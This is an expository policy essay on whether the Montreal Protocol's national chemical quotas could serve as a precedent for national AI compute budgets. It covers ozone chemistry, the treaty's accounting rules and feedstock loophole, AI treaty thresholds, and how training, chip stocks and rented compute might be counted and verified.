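# The Montreal Protocol's national quotas as a precedent for compute budgets

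## The ozone treaty and the idea of a compute budget

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 international treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each country may make and use in a year. The limits are percentages of what the country made and used in an earlier base year, and they fall over time, to zero for most of the chemicals. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once used to cool refrigerators and propel hairspray, and which destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nearly every country has ratified the treaty.

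Some researchers now want governments to limit the computing work that goes into training artificial intelligence. One way would be a compute budget, which would cap the total computing work a country may devote to AI training over a fixed period, such as a year. No treaty sets such a limit, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available technology, describes international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. The Protocol's national quotas, by contrast, have been in force since 1989, and their record shows what a quota system needs in order to work, at least for chemicals.

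### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill. In 1928 a team under Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, made a substitute that was nonflammable and, at ordinary concentrations, nontoxic. It was the first commercially important CFC, a small molecule of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers soon also used CFCs to propel paint and deodorant from spray cans, make the bubbles in insulating foam, cool the air in cars and clean circuit boards. Halons, related compounds that contain bromine, went into fire extinguishers.

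CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. The same stability made them dangerous to the atmosphere, because neither rain nor sunlight near the ground removes them. A molecule of the most common types lasts for fifty to a hundred years, long enough for air currents to carry it into the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres up and holds most of the planet's ozone. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two, absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and plankton.

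High in the stratosphere the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The free chlorine then takes part in a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction takes it out of this cycle. This is why world CFC output of around a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s, modest for the chemical industry, could thin a layer that surrounds the whole planet.

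The chemistry also means that a treaty has to limit the world's total CFC emissions. CFCs from every country mix in the same air, and the harm depends on how much the world releases over decades. No single spray can or factory does measurable damage, so a rule that covered only the largest users would not cap the total.

### From Vienna to Kigali

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the chlorine hypothesis in 1974. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and manufacturers often pointed this out. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway nonetheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s. The European Community instead froze its capacity to produce the main CFCs and cut their use in aerosols by 30 percent. When international talks began in the early 1980s, each side pressed for a worldwide version of the rule it already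 had at home.

The talks produced a compromise, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985. The convention committed its signatories to research and further negotiation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it imposed no binding restriction on emissions and left the choice of restrictions to later protocols.

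Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third. No model had predicted a loss on that scale. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of this "ozone hole" when negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987. Governments had a good theory and an alarming observation, but they signed before the release of the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine.

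Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. States that ratify it are called parties, and the chemicals on its lists are called controlled substances. The first list had five CFCs and three halons. For the CFCs, each industrialised party agreed to limit its yearly production and consumption to 1986 levels from July 1989, to 80 percent of those levels by July 1993, and to 50 percent by July 1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries that used very little per head could delay each step by ten years.

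Every later revision has kept the basic bargain of yearly national limits on production and consumption, which fall on dates known in advance, with later dates for developing countries. The Protocol also got around the old quarrel over spray cans by fixing each party's quantity and mostly letting it choose which uses to give up first. A government could ban aerosols, tax refrigerants, or issue permits to manufacturers.

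The 1987 cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere, and by the spring of 1988 there was evidence of ozone loss well outside the Antarctic. The parties therefore tightened the terms quickly. In London in 1990 they turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, added two widely used solvents to the list, and created a fund to pay for the transition in developing countries. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the CFC phase-out forward to the start of 1996 for industrialised parties. They also limited HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. Developing countries had until 2010 to end production and consumption of CFCs.

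The last major extension, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, added HFCs to the Protocol. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment requires its parties to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent, the industrialised countries by 2036 and the developing ones in the 2040s. The Protocol thus became a climate treaty as well, while keeping its quotas and its separate schedules for industrialised and developing countries.

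Finke reviewed the exit clauses of eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found that no state has ever used those in the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement.

### What compute is

In AI, compute means computing work or the hardware that does it. The work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. AI developers rely on specialised chips that perform many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with that capacity.

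To train an AI model, a computer runs through a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a large model takes a great deal of computation in one concentrated effort. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy a single H100 at full speed for about 32 years, or a thousand of them for about twelve days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about three times that much computation.

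The amount of compute used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, but it becomes less reliable over time. Through algorithmic progress, researchers keep finding training methods that achieve the same result with less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, after five years a fixed limit would allow capabilities that needed about 243 times as much compute when the limit was set.

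Efficiency gains helped the ozone treaty, but they would work against a compute treaty. When manufacturers learned to build a refrigerator with half the CFCs, the damage per refrigerator also fell by half. A developer who learns to train a model with half the compute still gets an equally capable model, with any danger it poses undiminished.

### Thresholds and the splitting problem

Most existing rules and proposals apply to individual training runs. A developer whose run exceeds a set number of FLOP must report it, obtain a licence, or stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that such thresholds already appear in legislation as well as in proposals. They are attractive because they leave small users alone.

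Per-run thresholds also invite evasion. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer wants to use 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can train to just below the threshold, save the parameters, and start a "new" run from them, or train a dozen smaller models separately and combine them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this task splitting and treats it as an important weakness of limits that work chip by chip. Developers can evade limits on the size of a computing cluster in a similar way, by running the pieces in different places or at different times. The paper concludes that cluster limits make sense only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total compute use over time.

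Better accounting would close part of the gap. In one proposed design, secure processors would issue a "receipt" with each intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up all the operations behind a final set of parameters, however many runs it took. This would catch a developer who saves and restarts, but the total would leave out the many separate experiments through which a laboratory learns how to train its next model, because each of those produces a different set of parameters.

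A budget deals with splitting by ignoring runs altogether. If a country's training runs in a year use C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ, a threshold T requires that each of them stay below T, while a budget B requires that

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ ≤ B.

Cutting a run into ten pieces changes the individual terms and leaves the sum where it was.

A compute budget requires someone to count all training, including the small runs that a per-run threshold can safely overlook. It also doesn't restrict how a country uses its allowance. A government could put the whole year's allowance into one enormous model, or start a run in December and finish it in January on the next year's allowance. With CFCs this would hardly matter, since the effect on the atmosphere depends on the total. But the people who propose limits on AI mostly fear what a single very capable system might do. For their purposes, a budget looks like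 a poor replacement for a per-run threshold, though it could supplement one.

### What the published drafts would limit

National budgets are almost entirely missing from the treaty drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and don't specify numerical limits. The other four limit training runs, hardware speed, or both. These are the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the policy plan *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

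| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Limits on hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of a finished model | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; licence above 10¹⁷ |
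| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second; licence above 10¹⁸ |

The strictest ban begins at a threshold a thousand times lower than the most permissive one. None of these figures is a national total, so a country could comply with any of them while its overall training compute doubled every year, as long as no single run or installation grew too large.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully worked-out text and sets the lowest limits. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the frontier. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in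 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. This limit would slow anyone using undeclared chips to break the training ban. Under favourable assumptions, a run of 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s takes about a week, and a run of 10²⁴ takes two years.

As that last calculation shows, a hardware limit is close to a compute budget, because chips' speed multiplied by their running time gives the total computation they perform. Sixteen H100s running all year at the rate assumed in the draft can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A treaty that limited the number of AI chips in a country would therefore also limit the country's yearly compute, though the limit would cover inference as well as training.

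Two of the eight proposals do include caps on chip production. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council, at first the United States and China, limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, while allowing for modest growth and the replacement of ageing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose production quotas for countries or blocs, each of which would divide its quota among its own chipmakers. This is the closest of the eight to the Montreal design, but it still differs considerably because it would govern how many new chips a country makes. Many countries with large data centres make no advanced chips, and chips already installed would keep working.

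Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed an earlier per-run limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Their treaty would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those from 10²¹ upwards. The "global cap" applies to each system separately, everywhere in the world, rather than to the world's total compute. They expected algorithmic progress to make lower thresholds necessary, and their draft required the parties to review the thresholds at least once a year. The Montreal Protocol set out its first cuts in the treaty itself, but neither Miotti and Wasil's draft nor the later one by Scher and colleagues includes a schedule of reductions. The later draft leaves changes to a technical body, subject to the council's veto.

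### A test of periodic caps

Barnett comes closest to examining a budget over time. His 2025 study describes a cap on the total operations that one actor, such as a researcher or company, may use in a period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. Officials could enforce the cap by allocating time on central cloud computers or through counters built into the chips. Barnett asked whether such caps would slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

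He catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much compute each had taken to develop. He then counted how many would have fit under caps of various sizes. The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow research with such caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. The published experiments behind the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 4 percent of the monthly allowance in Barnett's example. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, though some of these needed many chips at once for brief tests.

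The method could understate or overstate the effect of caps. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the true compute use was higher. But researchers under a cap would economise, so Barnett thinks his count overstates the effect of caps. He also compared each innovation's total with a cap and did not simulate allowances that renew every month. With renewal, a team could spread a project over several periods, although the same allowance would have to cover all of its other work. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the typical such innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps near that level might begin to restrict such work.

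A national compute budget would be far larger than one laboratory's, so a government could meet it by cutting back a few giant training runs while thousands of small experiments continued to make the remaining compute more productive. For this reason, Barnett wants caps combined with other legal measures, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research directly, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without such restrictions, a budget would have to keep falling to remain equally effective.

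### The Protocol in writing about AI

Several authors have held up the ozone treaty as a model for AI, usually in a paragraph or less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for developing countries, although the consensus was less complete in 1987 than this suggests. It cautions that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actor and has more immediate competitive stakes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the treaty's success partly to a clearly defined scope, and argues for a dedicated track on advanced AI at the international summits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as an example of harm to people who had no part in making or selling the product, and gives the emissions of data centres as the AI parallel.

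Finke uses the history most deliberately, but he borrows from the Vienna Convention. That agreement left the choice of restrictions for later, and he suggests that an AI agreement could do the same with the conditions for lifting them. Unlike the Convention, his agreement would limit training compute from the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions the Protocol only as an example of how Congress changes American law to carry out a treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead cite OPEC's oil production targets and the US Drug Enforcement Administration's limits on controlled drugs as precedents for chip quotas.

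None of these works examines how each of the Protocol's quota rules, including those on base years, transfers and exemptions, would work if applied to compute. The comparison in the following sections is therefore largely original. Any judgement about compute budgets that cites no source is an argument from the ozone record and is only as strong as that argument.

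## What counts as production and consumption

The Protocol's quotas depend on how governments calculate production and consumption, which the treaty defines more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A country's official production of a banned chemical can be zero in a year when its factories make thousands of tonnes of it, and CFCs that leak from its old refrigerators don't count towards its consumption.

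### The formulas

Article 1 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) contains the two basic definitions:

Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another one. A country can deduct destroyed chemicals only if the parties have approved the technology used to destroy them. Recycled material does not count as production because it was counted when it was new. Chemicals inside finished products do not count as imports. If a country imports refrigerators, the CFCs in them already count toward the consumption of the country whose factory filled them.

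The limits apply to groups of related chemicals. To add up a group, each party multiplies every quantity by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. For the chemicals i in a group,

Production = Σ ODPᵢ × (madeᵢ − destroyedᵢ − feedstockᵢ)

Consumption = production + Σ ODPᵢ × (importsᵢ − exportsᵢ)

and the results are in ODP-tonnes. The five CFCs on the original list form one group, with ODPs between 0.6 and 1.0. The three halons, with ODPs from 3 to 10, form another, so a country cannot make more halons by giving up CFCs. For HFCs, which do not deplete ozone, the parties use global-warming potentials as the weights.

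Take an imaginary country that makes CFC-12, a refrigerant with an ODP of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent with an ODP of 0.8.

| | CFC-12 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Effect in ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 10,000 | 5,000 | +14,000 |
| Destroyed | 500 | 0 | −500 |
| Used as feedstock | 0 | 2,000 | −1,600 |
| **Production** | | | **11,900** |
| Imports | 0 | 1,000 | +800 |
| Exports to parties | 3,000 | 0 | −3,000 |
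| Exports to a non-party | 500 | 0 | no deduction |
| **Consumption** | | | **9,700** |

The Protocol weights each chemical by its expected damage to the ozone layer, so a country that has reached its production limit can make another 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 by giving up 800 tonnes of CFC-12. Its government can choose between refrigeration and clean circuit boards without changing the total expected damage.

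Before 1993, the 500 tonnes that went to a non-party would have counted as an ordinary export, which the exporter could deduct from its consumption. The rule changed because an export to a non-party has no matching import among the parties. When parties trade with each other, one party's exports are another's imports, so the trade cancels out and their total consumption equals their total production. If the exporter could still deduct the 500 tonnes, no party's consumption would include them.

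The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), the yearly data report from the treaty's administrative office, gives the full versions of both formulas:

Production = total made − destroyed − made for domestic feedstock use − exported for feedstock use − methyl bromide made for quarantine and pre-shipment use − HFC-23 captured for destruction

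Consumption = production + (imports − imports for feedstock or quarantine use) − (exports − exports for feedstock or quarantine use − exports to non-parties)

For HFCs, the rule on exports to non-parties starts only in 2033. Certain parties may also deduct process agents, which are chemicals that aid a reaction, for example as solvents, without becoming part of the product.

The result can be negative. In 2025 the European Union's consumption of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and chemical raw material, was minus 8,486 ODP-tonnes. This happens when companies destroy or export more than they make and import that year, drawing on stockpiles or recycled material. The formulas count what enters and leaves the market in a year, but not how much a country already holds.

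### Supply and emissions

The treaty's stated purpose, in its preamble, is to control "total global emissions". But its limits all apply to supply, and no party has to measure what escapes from its refrigerators. The text contains no explanation for this, but the practical reasons are not hard to infer.

Governments can measure production and imports more easily than emissions. They can locate chemical plants, and only 15 parties reported making any of the fully phased-out substances in 2024. A factory that sells by weight already keeps the necessary records, and imports pass through customs. Emissions come from appliances, foam boards and fire extinguishers in homes and businesses everywhere, often decades after someone filled them, so no inspectorate could measure each source.

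Supply is also a good proxy for emissions in the long run. CFCs are so stable that whatever is made will eventually escape unless someone destroys it or converts it into another chemical. Total emissions cannot exceed total production plus what was already in circulation. A limit on production alone would have put no direct obligation on the many countries without a CFC factory, which may be why the treaty also limits consumption.

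The weakness of the proxy is that emissions can come long after production. Chemists call the CFCs and other controlled substances in existing equipment and foam "banks". These leak legally for as long as the equipment lasts. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes how Megan Lickley of Georgetown University and her colleagues studied why the expected date of recovery had slipped. In 2006, an international assessment projected that ozone-depleting gases in the stratosphere would return to their 1980 level in 2049. The 2022 assessment put the date at 2066.

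Part of those 17 years came from better estimates of how long the gases survive in the atmosphere. Another important part came from higher-than-expected emissions, including leaks from old equipment. Unreported production also contributed, but Lickley says cheating played only a minor role.

The parties are now turning to the banks. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that the treaty's fund is helping 127 developing countries inventory their used or unwanted substances and plan how to dispose of them. Many governments are therefore still finding out how much they have, nearly four decades after Montreal. The delay did not ruin the ozone treaty, because a stock that leaks and is not refilled must shrink. A stock of AI chips does not shrink in this way, as the calculation below shows.

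### Feedstock

The feedstock deduction is by far the largest exclusion. In 2024, 20 parties used about 2.2 million tonnes of controlled substances as feedstock, twice as much as in 2010. HCFCs made up nearly two-thirds of the 2024 total.

Some of these chemicals still have other legal uses. But factories also made almost 596,000 tonnes of substances whose phase-out dates have passed for every country, including 353,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 179,000 tonnes of CFCs. About 93 percent of the 596,000 tonnes was feedstock for use in the country that made it, and another 4 percent was exported for feedstock use. The headline figures exclude all of this. The 137 parties that had reported for 2025 by August 2026 had a combined CFC consumption of minus 276 ODP-tonnes.

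Leaving feedstock out makes sense if the chemical is all used up. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exclusion to two beliefs from the 1990s. The treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 percent of what they produced. It also expected feedstock use to shrink, because carbon tetrachloride had been a major raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which the treaty was phasing out.

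Both beliefs proved wrong. Feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Much of the new demand came from the refrigerants that replaced CFCs and HCFCs, and from plastics such as Teflon and a polymer used in electric-car batteries. In the Eos article *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*, Luke Western, who worked on the study, compared this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

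The leaks are also larger than 0.5 percent, and the clearest evidence came from carbon tetrachloride. After 2010, when its other uses had ended, several tens of thousands of tonnes still entered the atmosphere each year, far more than the old leakage rate and the known legacy sources could account for. Scientists now put losses at 4.3 percent of production. At that rate, about 15,000 tonnes of the carbon tetrachloride made in 2024 would escape.

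For the other feedstocks, researchers inferred global emissions from air measurements, divided them by the production countries reported, and got 2 to 4 percent. A separate estimate, built up from industrial data, came to 3.6 percent, made up of 2.5 percent in production, 0.5 percent in distribution and 0.6 percent in conversion to the final product. The agreement between two such different methods makes the higher figure fairly convincing.

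Reimann and colleagues then projected emissions to 2100. If plants leaked only 0.5 percent, as the panel originally assumed, ozone-depleting gases over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2066. At present leakage rates the date is 2073, a delay of 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. With no feedstock emissions, recovery would come in 2065, so at the leakage rate the panel assumed, the exclusion would have delayed recovery by about a year.

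These dates depend on guesses about future demand for particular products. In the main scenario, carbon tetrachloride production grows by 4 percent a year until 2034 and then levels off. If all feedstock use kept growing until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. The category also includes leaks of unwanted by-products, which a limit on feedstock alone would not remove.

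More than 95 percent of the feedstock is used up, in line with the definition. The mistake was to put no limit on the rest, which then grew along with the chemical industry. Susan Solomon, a co-author of the study, told Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, that the world now produces ozone-depleting substances almost entirely for feedstock. But reopening a definition is difficult after an industry has grown up around it. At the parties' meeting in November 2025, a group negotiating over feedstock could not reach agreement (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

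### Process agents and quarantine fumigation

The rules for process agents are much tighter. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting provisions and clarifications associated with reporting of information*, the deduction covers only listed applications in plants that were operating before 1999. Industrialised countries must also have cut emissions from these plants to levels the parties define as insignificant, and developing countries to levels the fund's executive committee considers achievable at reasonable cost.

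Only China, the European Union, Israel and the United States still report such uses, and each has its own ceilings:

| Party | Process agents added or consumed (tonnes a year) | Maximum emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,103 | 313 |
| European Union | 921 | 15 |
| Israel | 3.5 | 0 |
| United States | 2,300 | 181 |

The emission ceilings add up to 509 tonnes a year. China may emit up to 28 percent of the quantity it is allowed to use, compared with less than 2 percent for the European Union. Still, the exclusion can grow only if the parties vote to expand it.

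Quarantine fumigation has no such ceiling. Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, and exporters and port authorities use it on grain, timber and fruit so that pests don't travel with the cargo. Most of the gas then goes into the air. The parties know this but still exclude the use from the count, presumably because they value the pest control.

In 2024, 39 parties used about 8,000 tonnes (4,800 ODP-tonnes) of methyl bromide for this purpose. The total was nearly 11,000 tonnes in 2010. Between those years, American use fell from 3,844 to 1,625 tonnes and India's rose from 379 to 1,707, with neither country needing permission.

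How a shipment is labelled can determine whether a country has broken the treaty. Sri Lanka first reported 34 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide consumption for 2024, when its limit was zero. It later confirmed that the gas had been for quarantine and pre-shipment use, which does not count toward the limit, and its consumption was revised to zero. The correction may well have been right, but air measurements could hardly have confirmed it. *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks* reported that methyl bromide in the air of Mianyang, a city in Sichuan, was 223 percent above the global background. Its possible explanations included past soil fumigation, rapeseed fields and the burning of crop waste.

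### New chips and working chips

Suppose that a treaty on AI chips copied the Protocol's formula for consumption. A country begins the year with 10 million H100-equivalents. It makes another 4 million, imports 1 million and exports 2 million. Its consumption for the year is

4 million + 1 million − 2 million = 3 million.

It now has 13 million. Chips rarely run at full speed, so assume that they average 40 percent of the H100's 990 trillion operations a second. In a year of 31,536,000 seconds, the 13 million can perform

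13,000,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Chips that the country already owned do 77 percent of this work, and the quota does not apply to them. The table shows how the total changes with the quota.

| Case | H100-equivalents in service | FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption of 3 million | 13 million | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Quota cuts consumption to 1.5 million | 11.5 million | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
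| Quota cuts consumption to zero | 10 million | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Consumption of 3 million, with chips at 60 percent of full speed | 13 million | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

Halving the quota reduces the year's compute by about 12 percent, and banning new chips entirely reduces it by 23 percent. Software that used the chips more fully would more than offset either cut.

Unlike a kilogram of CFC, which can escape only once, a chip keeps computing until it breaks or its owner replaces it. If every chip lasted exactly six years, a constant quota of 3 million new chips a year would let the country's stock grow until it reached 18 million. A quota on new chips eventually limits computation because chips wear out, but for the first several years it mostly limits growth. It would therefore be poorly suited to treaty proposals to stop dangerous training runs at once.

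The Protocol's own formula suggests a remedy. It deducts whatever a party destroys. If a chip treaty did the same for scrapped chips, consumption would equal the yearly change in the stock:

chips at end of year = chips at start of year + consumption.

Negotiators could then limit the left-hand side, the total number of H100-equivalents in a country. They would need a reliable inventory on the first day, which the ozone treaty never required for CFCs. They would also have to monitor what owners scrapped, because scrapping a chip that was about to fail would bring the same deduction as scrapping a healthy one of the same model.

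The definition would have to change in two other ways. It would have to count chips inside finished products, because AI chips usually reach a data centre inside assembled servers and a rule that ignored them would miss most of the trade. It would also have to count second-hand chips whenever they crossed a border, because a used H100 adds as much capacity as a new one.

### The unit

Each CFC has an ozone-depletion potential (ODP) that its manufacturer cannot change. The equivalent for chips is a conversion rate into H100s, which chip designers can work around.

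*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, measures chips in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. It also offers an alternative, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast, so the product stays about the same.

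Neither measure includes how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, and both matter a great deal. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within American export limits. It counts as about 15 percent of an H100, but its memory is faster, and it is worth much more than 15 percent for running large trained models. A treaty that affected large sums of money would encourage many more such designs. The parties to the Protocol can revise an ODP by vote, and the revision normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice. For chips, someone would have to revise the weights with almost every new chip.

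Counting operations would avoid the problem of old chips and most of the problem of conversion rates. The companion draft counts a training run's FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as the number of operations performed, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers. But operations can't be counted at a border or a factory gate, so an inspector needs access to the data centre.

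*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check it, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then try to show that too few unexplained chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remained for a violation.

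In the example above, the country's 13 million chips supply 114 billion chip-hours a year. A single training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban, takes about 700,000 chip-hours. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.0006 percent of the country's computing. No accounting system is likely to be that precise, although inspectors could narrow the search by excluding computers too weak for such a run.

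A national budget can tolerate much larger errors, which is an advantage for anyone who cares about the total. If inspectors failed to explain 1 percent of the chip-hours, they would still know the country's total to within 1 percent, even though the unexplained chip-hours could include 1,600 forbidden runs.

### Compute rented across borders

CFCs have to be shipped to their users, and customs officers can weigh them when they cross a border. But a company can rent chips in another country, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. Because no chips cross a border, this would not count as consumption by the company's home country under the Montreal formula.

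If a company in one country rents chips in another, the world total is still correct as long as both countries belong to the treaty and each counts the chips on its own territory. The work counts against the host country's budget. Rental would let a country with a small budget train models using a larger neighbour's budget, but it would not raise the sum of the two budgets.

Renting from a country outside the treaty is more serious, since that computation would appear in nobody's accounts. The parties could borrow the Protocol's rule on exports to non-parties and define

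national compute use = compute performed at home + compute rented abroad − compute rented out to customers in other parties.

Computing done for a customer outside the treaty would count toward the host country's total, and computing done on a non-party's chips would count toward the total of the customer's country. This would be difficult because governments would have to know who each customer was. Shipping papers show where a drum of CFC is going, but a cloud customer may be a subsidiary, or a reseller with customers of its own.

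The United States has already had to face this question in its export controls, because Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this remote access by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Under such a rule, it matters who the customer is as well as where the chip is. But the rule is a condition on access to American technology, whereas a treaty would need comparable records from every country with large data centres.

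### Inference as the new feedstock

A budget for AI training would presumably exclude inference, since that is how most people use AI and few governments would agree to ration it. The case for excluding feedstock is similar, in that the activity is valuable and supposedly does not contribute to the harm.

An exemption for inference in a compute budget would be harder to enforce than the Protocol's exemption for feedstock. A molecule of feedstock that has become part of a plastic cannot turn back into a CFC, and the quality of the valves and pipes limits how much escapes. But an AI chip that answers customers' questions in the morning can train a model in the afternoon, and the only limit on this is the inspectors' ability to tell the two activities apart.

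Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines training and inference. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. The companion draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters and explicitly lists reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning runs count as training.

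The classification is less clear when a developer separates the steps. A company could run a model for paying customers, save its best answers, and train a new model on them months later. Whether the original computation counted as "training" would depend on what someone later did with the output. Sri Lanka's methyl bromide raised a similar difficulty, but an official could at least ask to see the fumigated cargo.

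Even small leaks would matter. Suppose the country in the example devotes 70 percent of its 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP to inference, which is exempt, and the remaining 30 percent to training, which uses up its training budget. If 3.6 percent of the supposed inference, the same share that leaks from feedstock plants, were really training, the country would exceed its budget by about 8 percent, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for 4,000 runs at the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The leak would grow with the amount of exempt compute, even if inspectors became no worse at detecting it.

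Scher and Thiergart see some hope in restricting the connections between chips. Many groups of chips training one model together must exchange large volumes of data about how to adjust its parameters, while a group answering questions in text needs to send out very little. In one arrangement they describe, 128 chips have fast links to each other and only a slow link to the outside. This would allow efficient inference but make it impractical for many such groups to train a large model together. They think engineers could build this with small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access.

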